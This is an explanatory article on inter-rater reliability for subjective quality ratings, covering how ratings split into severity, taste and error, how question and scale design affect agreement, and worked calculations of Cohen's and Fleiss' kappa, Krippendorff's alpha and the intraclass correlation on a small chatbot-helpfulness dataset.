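# Inter-rater reliability and label aggregation for subjective quality ratings

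## What a subjective rating contains

A subjective quality rating is a score that a person gives in answer to a question with no agreed right answer, such as how helpful a chatbot's reply is or how natural a synthetic voice sounds. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) use four pictures of pets to contrast this with ordinary labelling. People typically agree on which animals are cats and which are dogs, but they start to differ when judging whether each animal looks calm, neutral or playful, and they can't look up who is right. Companies and researchers still collect subjective ratings in large numbers. They usually have several people rate each item (the reply, clip or picture), combine the scores into one label, and use the labels to train and test AI models.

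Speech and video engineers routinely measure quality by asking listeners or viewers to rate each file from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average rating is the file's mean opinion score. *MOS-Bias* (2026) describes this score as the gold standard for judging synthetic speech. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers also train models to predict the score directly from the audio.

Chatbot developers use helpfulness ratings to train reward models, which score a chatbot's outputs to guide its further training. For one public dataset of these ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated pairs of answers to the same prompt. For the related *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people said which of two answers was better, and by how much.

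Ratings are used to select the images that image generators are trained on. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited a model that predicts how people would score a picture from 1 to 10. The non-profit LAION used the model to pick about 1.2 billion images from a web collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection. One of the three sets of ratings used to train the predictor came from just 18 volunteers.

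Researchers also use ratings to rank finished systems. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models each sum up the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Three Bangla speakers each scored every result from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 judgements.

### A worked dataset

As a much smaller example, suppose four raters score six chatbot answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

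| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

By mean rating, A and B are the best answers and E and F the worst. C and D both have a mean of 3.0, but all four raters gave C a 3, while raters 1 and 3 gave D the lowest score on the scale and raters 2 and 4 gave it the highest. Unless carelessness caused the split, D is divisive.

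### The parts of a rating

Statisticians who study ratings break each one into a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater severity + rater-by-item taste + momentary error

The overall mean is the average of all the ratings, here 3.0. It reflects the scale and the general run of the items.

The item effect is the distance between an item's own average and the overall mean. It is +1.5 for A and zero for both C and D. Ideally, the item's average would include everyone who might have rated it, so the average from the panel (the raters who actually judged it) is only an estimate. Psychologists call this part of a rating shared taste, and its size depends heavily on the question raters are asked. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, raters' shared standards accounted for more of the variation than their individual ones in ratings of how masculine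 a face looked, but for less in ratings of trustworthiness.

Rater severity is a person's tendency to score everything lower, or higher, than others do. The differences can be large. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, the three annotators gave the same emojis average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. *MOS-Bias* found that male listeners consistently give higher scores than female listeners, and that the gap is widest for poor recordings. Because this gap changes with the item, it is not purely severity, and some of it belongs under taste.

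Severity is harder to interpret. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, give the example of a listener who rates three recordings 1, 2 and 3 when their average ratings are 3, 4 and 5. The listener may enjoy the recordings as much as anyone but use high numbers sparingly, or may really like all three less, and the scores would be the same in either case. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* excludes severity from its estimate of how much of an impression is personal.

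In the worked dataset, raters 1 and 3 appear harsher than raters 2 and 4 only because they rated answer D low. With D included, raters 1 and 3 average 2.67 and raters 2 and 4 average 3.33. Without D, all four average exactly 3.0.

Rater-by-item taste is a person's lasting reaction to a particular item, beyond what the item's general standing and the person's general severity explain. Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, measured it for facial attractiveness and argued that experts had misread a common reliability statistic and so overstated how far people share a standard of beauty. By Honekopp's estimate, as Bruder and colleagues report it, only about half of the stable variance in attractiveness ratings was shared (variance is the usual statistical measure of spread). The shared part was smaller in Bruder and colleagues' own study of voices, in which 62 listeners rated 330 recordings of singing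 and speech on two occasions. Rater-by-item taste made up between 59% and 75% of the stable variance, depending on the style, or 80% to 90% if severity is also counted as taste.

Momentary error is the part of a rating that would change if the same rater rated the same item again. It can come from a lapse of attention, a slip of the mouse, or wavering between 3 and 4. Ratings of liking contain a lot of it. When listeners rated the same voices twice, the correlation between each listener's two sets of ratings averaged 0.49 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.78.

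### Why one rating cannot separate taste from error

Rater 1 gave answer D a score of 1. The overall mean is 3.0, D's item effect is zero and rater 1's apparent severity is −0.33, so the predicted score is 2.67. The actual score is 1.67 points lower. This difference combines taste and error, and one score isn't enough to separate them. Rater 1 may dislike D intensely, may have misread it, or both.

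Adding more raters or items does not solve this, because every new rating has its own undivided remainder. The pattern across raters can give a hint, since it would be something of a coincidence if raters 1 and 3 had both slipped to the bottom of the scale on the same answer while the other two slipped to the top. But four scores are too few to conclude much from.

A second rating of the same item by the same person helps separate taste from momentary error, because taste carries over to the second rating while most of the error does not. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* made this comparison. When raters judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, their first and second answers correlated at 0.87 and the answers of different raters at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in the ratings was shared. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Raters were less consistent with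 themselves when judging dominance, and they also had stable differences of opinion.

When people rate an item again, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make temporary error look like stable taste. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* tested this for beauty ratings of photographs and concluded that the effect of memory was small enough to neglect. This is less reassuring for tasks with only a few long, memorable items.

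Sadab and Sakhawat attribute 29.1% of the variance in their emoji ratings to the annotator, 7.3% to the sentence and 22.9% to particular pairings of annotator and sentence. They could estimate the effect of the pairings because each annotator scored eight emoji summaries of every sentence. A further 32.6% is a residual, which they describe as noise. But each annotator scored each summary only once, so the residual must also contain any liking an annotator had for one particular summary. Separating that liking from noise would require repeat ratings.

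### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement, reliability and validity are distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. Raters agree when they give an item the same score. Their ratings are reliable when they distinguish between items consistently, so that an item one rater ranks high tends to rank high with other raters. Ratings are valid when they measure the quality the question was about.

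Agreement and reliability can each occur without the other. If all four raters had given all six answers a 3, as they did with C, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings would be unreliable because they would not distinguish better answers from worse ones. The listener who gives 1, 2 and 3 where others give 3, 4 and 5 never agrees with them on a score, but the ratings are still reliable because they put the recordings in the same order.

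*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale among LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters. Twelve of them scored essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart in severity, but all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Such a gap matters little if the scores are only used to rank the essays, but it is a problem if they are compared with a pass mark, and the correlations don't reveal it. Agreement coefficients, the single numbers that summarise how well raters agree, differ in whether they penalise such gaps.

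Reliability also depends on whether the score is one rater's or a panel's average. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* split a large set of beauty ratings into random halves 1,000 times and compared each picture's average score in the two halves. These averages correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of individual participants correlated with each other at only 0.40. Large enough groups will produce nearly the same averages even when their members have rather different tastes, so a figure like 0.976 is not evidence that people agree about beauty.

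Validity is the hardest of the three to check. Scores that are mostly noise cannot track any quality, so low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee it. A rater who always gives longer answers a higher score is very consistent but may be measuring only length. Something close to this happened in the emoji study, where the average number of emojis a system produced accounted for 78.7% of the variance between systems in their ratings. One annotator's ranking of the eight systems had a correlation of 0.95 with length. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the system in sixth place moved to first.

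### Two views of disagreement

On one view, answer D has a true helpfulness, probably somewhere near 3, and four raters are too few to be sure. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) explicitly assumes, for speech and video tests, that every file has a true quality and that the average vote approaches it as the number of voters grows. Individual voters may be biased upwards or downwards, but the paper assumes that these biases cancel across the whole population of voters. The expected squared gap between the panel's average and the true quality is then the variance of the individual votes divided by the number of votes. Disagreement enters this formula only as vote variance, which is treated as noise that can be reduced by adding voters.

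Pieper and Voran treat the convergence as an axiom and accept that nobody can observe the true quality, so no set of votes could prove them wrong. Their assumption is best judged by its usefulness. An engineer who must choose one way of compressing speech for millions of listeners has good reason to want the average listener's opinion.

The other tradition holds that D has no single true score. Two raters found it useless and two found it excellent, and this tradition treats that spread as the result. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) traces how this view developed among researchers who label text. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then showed, for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, that disagreement persists as more ratings are collected, which would not be expected if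 it were only noise. Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) formalizes the idea by replacing the single truth of older models with each annotator's own reading of each item. The recorded label is that reading plus noise.

Of the five parts of a rating, the dispute is over taste. The true-score view treats taste as error, while the other view treats it as part of what the rating should capture. Both views treat momentary error as error. Repeated ratings can show how much taste affects the ratings, which is little when people judge the gender of a face and a great deal when they say which voices they like. Measurement can't determine whether a label should preserve taste, because that depends on what the label is for.

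Even on the second view, not every split is a difference of opinion. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how readers link one sentence to the next, points out that some variation comes from annotators who misunderstood what they read. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds that the rating form can also produce disagreement. A rater who finds two answers equally defensible may still have to tick one, so two people with identical views can be recorded as disagreeing. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance, which seems the right starting point for D as well.

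Dataset builders usually have to decide how to treat disagreement between raters. HelpSteer2 collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed best, and then discarded answers on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. That last step removed about 10% of the samples. It would have removed D, since any three of D's four scores include both a 1 and a 5. AVA, a collection of about 255,000 competition photographs, instead kept the full distribution of votes for each picture. The photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor was trained on the same photographs but, as Taylor and colleagues point out, only on their average scores.

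## Setting the question, the scale and the rater pool

The wording of the question, the form of the answer and the choice of raters all affect how much raters disagree. Some changes to these raise agreement by reducing error, while others do so by changing what the ratings measure.

### One standard or each rater's own view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, every rater must apply the same standard, whether or not they agree with it. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own views. A social media company that removes posts under a written policy needs prescriptive labels, because its model has to apply that policy. A researcher who wants to know which posts people find hateful needs descriptive labels.

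Röttger and colleagues compared the two by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

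| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters asked to apply a common standard that was not spelled out agreed no more than raters asked for their opinions. The third group seems to have relied on personal judgement.

High agreement is a goal only for prescriptive work. If two raters apply the same rule to the same item and disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the designer can fix either problem. In descriptive work, raters give their personal views, so two raters who disagree may both have done what the designer asked. Röttger and colleagues conclude that an agreement coefficient for descriptive ratings can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the data are.

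A designer can nearly always raise agreement by adding rules, but doing so changes the question. In the worked dataset, a rule that an incomplete answer scores at most 2 might have brought all four raters together on answer D. The label would then record whether D was complete rather than whether people found it helpful. Some projects collect both kinds of label. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a set of AI-generated images that trained raters marked as safe or unsafe under set guidelines, and that crowd raters scored from 0 to 4 for harmfulness using their own judgment.

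Even a descriptive question has to make clear whose reaction it is about. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found large differences between raters' judgements of how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others. "Helpful" is ambiguous in the same way, since an answer can be useless to the rater but useful to the person who asked.

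Narrower questions tend to produce more agreement. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), raters scored the realism of generated images from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, was only 0.39. Agreement was clearly higher when raters marked the flawed areas and the researchers calculated the share of the image those areas covered. But the area of a flaw is not the same as realism, since a small flaw in a face may spoil an image more than a large one in the background.

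### Scores or comparisons

Raters can score items one at a time, as in the worked dataset, or compare two and choose the better one. Comparison removes the effect of rater severity, because someone who marks everything down by a point still puts the same item first. Differences in taste remain, so raters 1 and 3 would presumably pick C over D, while raters 2 and 4 would pick D.

O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee (2017), in *Rating by Ranking*, estimated how much ranking improves agreement by converting existing scores into each rater's own ranking of the items. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for film ratings, but only from 0.01 to 0.06 for ratings of jokes, so raters still disagreed almost as much about what is funny. However, none of the raters had compared items directly.

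Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate paintings and compare them in pairs. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5, then compared pairs after a two-day break, with ties allowed. To make the two methods comparable, the researchers also converted the scores into choices between the same pairs, counting equal scores as ties.

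| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Match between experts' rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Total working time | about 7 hours | about 108 hours |

The experts used the scale very differently, even though they could consult written descriptions of each level and reference paintings. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. Comparisons helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with colour. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. But the experts always scored the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

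Comparisons took about 15 times as long because there are many more pairs than paintings, but they can also be cheaper. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found that having professional translators choose the better of two translations cost about a third less than having them mark the errors in one translation at a time. It hardly improved agreement, with alpha rising from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Agreement was higher, at 0.251 and 0.359, when translators saw two translations together and marked the errors in both.

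The formats also differ in how often they produce ties. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for pairs of chatbot answers. The scores implied a tie for 40.8% of 500 pairs, while people comparing the answers directly called 30.9% equal. The two formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, usually because one produced a tie and the other a preference. They favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. Some disagreement would have occurred even within one format, since a person's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal".

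If raters can call a tie, they don't have to pick a side when they see no difference, but some use ties to avoid hard choices. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs equal, and those who called more pairs equal agreed less with the group.

A comparison also doesn't show how good either item is, because raters pick the better one whether both are bad or both are excellent. Zhao and colleagues therefore ordered the paintings using the comparisons, then used paintings with closely matching scores to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale.

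### The points on the scale

A scale with fewer points hides small differences. If the four raters in the worked dataset had only rated each answer as acceptable (3 or more) or unacceptable, they would have agreed completely on A, B, C and F. But A, B and C would all have received the same label, so the ratings would not show that A was better than C.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews the survey research on whether more scale points are better and calls the findings inconclusive. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' average scores were highly reliable on all three scales. They agreed most with the average scores of six language models on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so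 the experiment tested the range of numbers, not how many choices people had.

The way people enter a score can also affect consistency. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared rating forms for the sentiment of reviews and found that a single slider and a single row of ordered options gave more consistent results than a visual analogue scale, on which raters mark a position along a line.

The numbers at the ends of a scale affect how people interpret it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of an 11-point scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the ends were the same. In another experiment, renumbering a 1-to-7 scale as −3 to +3 moved answers towards the positive end. Scores from differently numbered scales are therefore not interchangeable, even after conversion to a common range.

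### Who the raters are

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) studied how the choice of raters affects safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Raters read 990 conversations and marked the chatbot's last reply in each as safe, unsafe or unsure on 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political references. Forty people rated each conversation, compared with the usual three to five. The researchers ran the study twice, four months apart, with 96 raters each time from two recruitment pools. The results below come from the second round, in which Pool 1 had 40 raters in India and 32 in the United States, and Pool 2 had 12 in each country.

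The raters were almost evenly divided on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small panel can easily miss such a split. If 40 raters divide 20 to 20, three of them chosen at random will all give the same answer about 23% of the time.

Some of these judgements are hard to make from a short exchange. *SimBench* (2025) gives an example from DICES, a related public collection of over 2.5 million ratings from almost 300 people (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). A user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters have to decide whether that reply is unsafe for any reason.

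Aroyo and colleagues also measured the distance between two raters' answers about the same conversation, where 0 means the answers were identical. The table shows the average distance between members of the same group.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Men | 0.031 | 0.085 |
| All | 0.030 | 0.064 |

Ratings from the United States were significantly closer to one another than to ratings from India. Women's ratings were similar to each other and significantly different from men's. The difference between the two pools was not significant. These distances measure how much people disagreed, but not which group called more replies unsafe.

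Women and men in the United States were about equally consistent with their own group. Much of the gender gap in India came from the men in Pool 2, whose average distance was 0.123. That pool had only 12 Indian raters in total, so a few men had a large effect on the figure.

Nineteen people took part in both rounds. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The average rater answered about 10,000 questions in a round, so for a typical rater ten contradictions would be about 0.1% of a round's answers, and 3,199 would be about a third. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters in this study must therefore come from individual raters answering inconsistently.

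Most rating studies rely on convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to reach, such as students or workers on a crowdsourcing platform. Such a sample can show that an item is divisive or that two groups within the sample differ, but not what share of Indians or Americans would call a reply unsafe, because the people who sign up may differ from those who don't. Adding raters from the same source gives a more precise estimate of opinion within that source, but doesn't make the sample more representative of the public. Balancing the sample by country and gender corrects only for those traits, and *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* cautions that demographics are only a proxy for who the raters are.

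Röttger and colleagues advise dataset builders to decide first whom the ratings should represent. Capturing the range of views in that population can take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. One study they cite had 641 people rate only 15 texts. Another chose a narrower population that it could reach, and asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists.

For prescriptive work, raters' skill matters more than whom they represent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers in the United States each applied the coding rules of a published study to 20 texts. They agreed with trained coders less than language models did, even on tasks where the trained coders agreed well with each other. This is a good reason not to use untrained workers to apply a detailed rulebook, but it doesn't justify replacing them when the aim is to learn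 what ordinary people think.

### Attention checks and gold questions

Paid raters can earn more per hour by clicking without reading, so designers add checks. An attention check is a simple instruction, such as to select "disagree" for the next question. A gold question looks like any other item, but the designer already has an answer to it. Designers drop raters who miss too many gold questions.

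Gold questions work only if every careful rater would give the same answer. Suppose an expert gives answer D a 5, and the designer makes D a gold question and drops anyone who scores it below 4. This removes raters 1 and 3, although they were no harsher than the others on the remaining answers. Raters 2 and 4 both gave D a 5, so D rises from a tie for third place to first place among the six answers. The remaining raters agree perfectly on D, and the data no longer show that raters 1 and 3 found it useless.

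A safer method is to choose gold questions whose answers don't depend on taste. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used items on which people had agreed very strongly in an earlier round. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two texts were, and included pairs of identical texts as gold questions. Such easy questions catch people who are not reading, but not those who misunderstand harder items.

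Repeating an item checks whether raters agree with themselves, so it doesn't penalise unusual opinions. In the text-similarity study, no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale. However, someone who answers everything with a 3 would also pass this check, and an honest rater may rate a borderline item differently the second time.

Designers can also ask raters to explain their judgements. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and paste a short extract to support their answer. The accuracy of single judgements against the official labels rose from 65% to 80%, and experienced workers took no longer. One worker called a page irrelevant to a search for dogs to adopt but pasted a passage about dogs that needed homes,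 so a second worker recognised the judgement as a slip. Official labels exist for this task, so the gain in accuracy may not carry over to matters of taste, but reasons can help distinguish a considered minority view from a mistake.

### Raters who answer with a language model

Crowd workers can now have a language model answer for them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed answers that appeared to come from a model.

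The problem varies greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval ratings above 98%. These figures are for suspected use, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model.

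Common checks did not cleanly separate suspected model users from other participants. Of the researchers who had noticed model-written answers, 63.6% regarded unusually fast completion as a sign of them, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users were no faster than the others. Only 67.4% of suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the leading chatbots could all answer it. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a model for the written questions and clicked through the rest carelessly. Suspected users also gave significantly different answers to six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions, which could be because they used a model's answers or because they clicked carelessly.

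Several workers who consult the same model may submit similar scores. This could inflate agreement coefficients, which treat the scores as independent. Xu and Malkin found that suspected model users' written answers were more alike than other people's, but did not test whether the same is true of scores.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use AI, but they had flagged only four of 50 without the request. On Mechanical Turk, many answers were still poor when copy and paste was disabled, and 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant replies or a bare "yes" or "no" to open questions. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. Both methods require participants to enter text, so a rating form that collects only clicks on a scale would need at least one written question.

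## Computing agreement from a pilot

Before paying for thousands of ratings, a designer can run a pilot in which several people rate a small set of items, then measure how well they agree. The worked dataset can serve as the pilot here.

Gwet's *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability* (2021) advises researchers to draw both items and raters at random from a population defined in advance. A coefficient from a few hand-picked answers applies only to those answers. Gwet adds that, for a given number of items and raters, the most precise design has every rater judge every item. If the raters divide the items among themselves instead, the result also depends on who got which item.

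### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the designer only wants to know whether an answer is good, meaning it scores 4 or 5. Raters 1 and 2 then compare as follows.

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: not good |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 2 (A, B) | 0 |
| Rater 1: not good | 1 (D) | 3 (C, E, F) |

The two raters agree on five of the six answers, so their percent agreement is 83%. But two people who never read the answers would also agree sometimes. Rater 1 calls two of the six answers good, and rater 2 calls three of them good. If each rater had assigned those labels at random, both would call a given answer "good" with probability 2/6 × 3/6 = 1/6, and both would call it "not good" with probability 4/6 × 3/6 = 1/3. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.5.

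Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67

The correction for chance can be large. Button, Snook and Grant (2020), in *Inter-Rater Agreement, Data Reliability, and The Crisis of Confidence in Psychological Research*, imagine two observers who watch 100 children and record whether each cooperates. They agree on 80 children, so percent agreement is 80%. If each observer says "yes" for half the children, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If each says "yes" for 80 children, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only 0.38. Percent agreement is still popular, probably because it is easy to calculate and understand. Button and colleagues cite a review of thirty years of two communication journals in which it was the most common measure.

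Cohen's kappa compares only two raters, so a pilot with four raters would give six values, one for each pair. On the good/not good question, these range from 0.25 (raters 1 and 4, and raters 3 and 4) to 1 (raters 1 and 3).

### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa gives a single measure of agreement for any number of raters. It doesn't depend on who gave which rating, so different people can judge different items, provided every item has the same number of ratings.

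Observed agreement is now the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over the items. Four raters make six pairs. All six pairs agree on A, C, E and F, three agree on B, and two agree on D, so the average is 0.806. Fleiss' kappa pools all the ratings to compute chance agreement. Nine of the 24 ratings are "good", a share of 0.375, so two ratings drawn at random match with probability 0.375² + 0.625² = 0.531. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.59.

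Percent agreement is ambiguous with more than two raters. In this example, the average pair agrees on 81% of the answers, but all four raters agree on only 67%. Anyone reporting percent agreement should state which of the two they mean.

### Why ordered scales need weights

On the original five-point scale, Fleiss' kappa is only 0.23, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. That is reasonable for unordered categories, such as types of animal, but not for a quality scale.

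Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. It is one minus the ratio of the average observed disagreement to the average disagreement expected by chance. With linear weights, the disagreement between two scores is the distance between them. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

Raters 1 and 2 differ by one point on A, four points on D and one point on F, and agree on the other three. Their average squared difference is (1 + 16 + 1) / 6 = 3.0. The average squared difference expected by chance is 3.89, calculated over all 36 pairings of a score from rater 1 with a score from rater 2. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 3.0 / 3.89 = 0.23.

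| Raters 1 and 2, five-point scale | All six answers | Without D |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Linear weights | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Weighting can raise or lower kappa. It lowers kappa when D is included, because the disagreement over D is as large as the scale allows, and raises it when D is left out, because the raters never differ by more than a point on the other answers. Unweighted kappa changes little between the two cases. Since the weights can affect the result this much, the designer should choose them before seeing the data.

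### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, several kinds of scale, and tables with gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The form of alpha for interval data, meaning scores whose steps are all the same size, measures disagreement by squared differences.

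Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer. Each answer has six pairs of ratings, so there are 36 pairs. Their squared differences add up to 88, and D contributes 64 of that. Observed disagreement is therefore 88 / 36 = 2.444.

Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, whichever answers they belong to. The 24 ratings form 276 pairs, and the squared differences add up to 1,152, so expected disagreement is 4.174. Alpha is 1 − 2.444 / 4.174 = 0.41.

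Alpha is quicker to compute from variances, because the average squared difference between pairs of numbers is twice their variance. The squared distances between each rating and its answer's mean add up to 22. Dividing by 18 (24 ratings minus 6 answer means) gives the mean square within items, 1.222. The squared distances from the overall mean of 3.0 add up to 48, and dividing by 23 gives the total mean square, 2.087. Alpha is 1 − 1.222 / 2.087, which is again 0.41.

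For other kinds of data, the designer replaces the squared difference with another measure of distance. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For ordinal data, where the points have an order but the steps may be unequal, the distance between two points depends on the number of ratings between them plus half the ratings at each of the two points. Steps between points that raters seldom use therefore add little distance. In the worked dataset, alpha is 0.26 if the scores are treated as unordered, 0.43 as ordinal and 0.41 as interval. Krippendorff's example, in which four observers code 12 items, gives 0.743, 0.815 and 0.849 respectively.

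That example is also missing 7 of its 48 possible ratings. Alpha uses whatever pairs of ratings an item has, so an item with only one rating drops out.

### The one-way intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items, so estimating it requires first measuring how much the items differ.

The six item effects are 1.5, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −1.5. Their squares add up to 6.5. Multiplying this sum by the four ratings per answer and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of answers) gives a mean square between items of 5.2.

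Some of that spread is accidental. Even if all six answers were equally helpful, their means would differ a little because the raters are inconsistent, and the mean square between items would then be about as large as the one within items. The estimate therefore subtracts one from the other:

item variance = (5.2 − 1.222) / 4 = 0.994

ICC(1) = 0.994 / (0.994 + 1.222) = 0.45

In general, with k ratings per item,

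ICC(1) = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

where "between" and "within" are the two mean squares. If the items have different numbers of ratings, an adjusted average takes the place of k. For N items with n ratings in total, it is (n − Σkᵢ²/n) / (N − 1), where kᵢ is the number of ratings of item i.

ICC(1) and interval alpha are close because they estimate the same quantity. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, derives both from a model in which each rating is an overall mean plus an item effect plus error. Alpha is lower because its total mean square understates the variance between items, capturing on average only 20/23 of it in the worked dataset. The gap shrinks as the number of items grows.

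Hughes simulated three pilots with 64 ratings each to see how large this bias can get. Alpha was too low by up to nearly 10% with 16 items and 4 raters, up to about 15% with 8 items and 8 raters, and up to about 30% with 4 items and 16 raters. When a pilot is meant to estimate alpha on a limited budget, it is therefore better to add items before adding raters.

### Two-way forms

The one-way ICC puts everything except the item effect into a single error term. If the same people rate every item, a two-way ICC can separate differences in rater severity from the remaining error. The designer must then decide whether those differences should count as disagreement.

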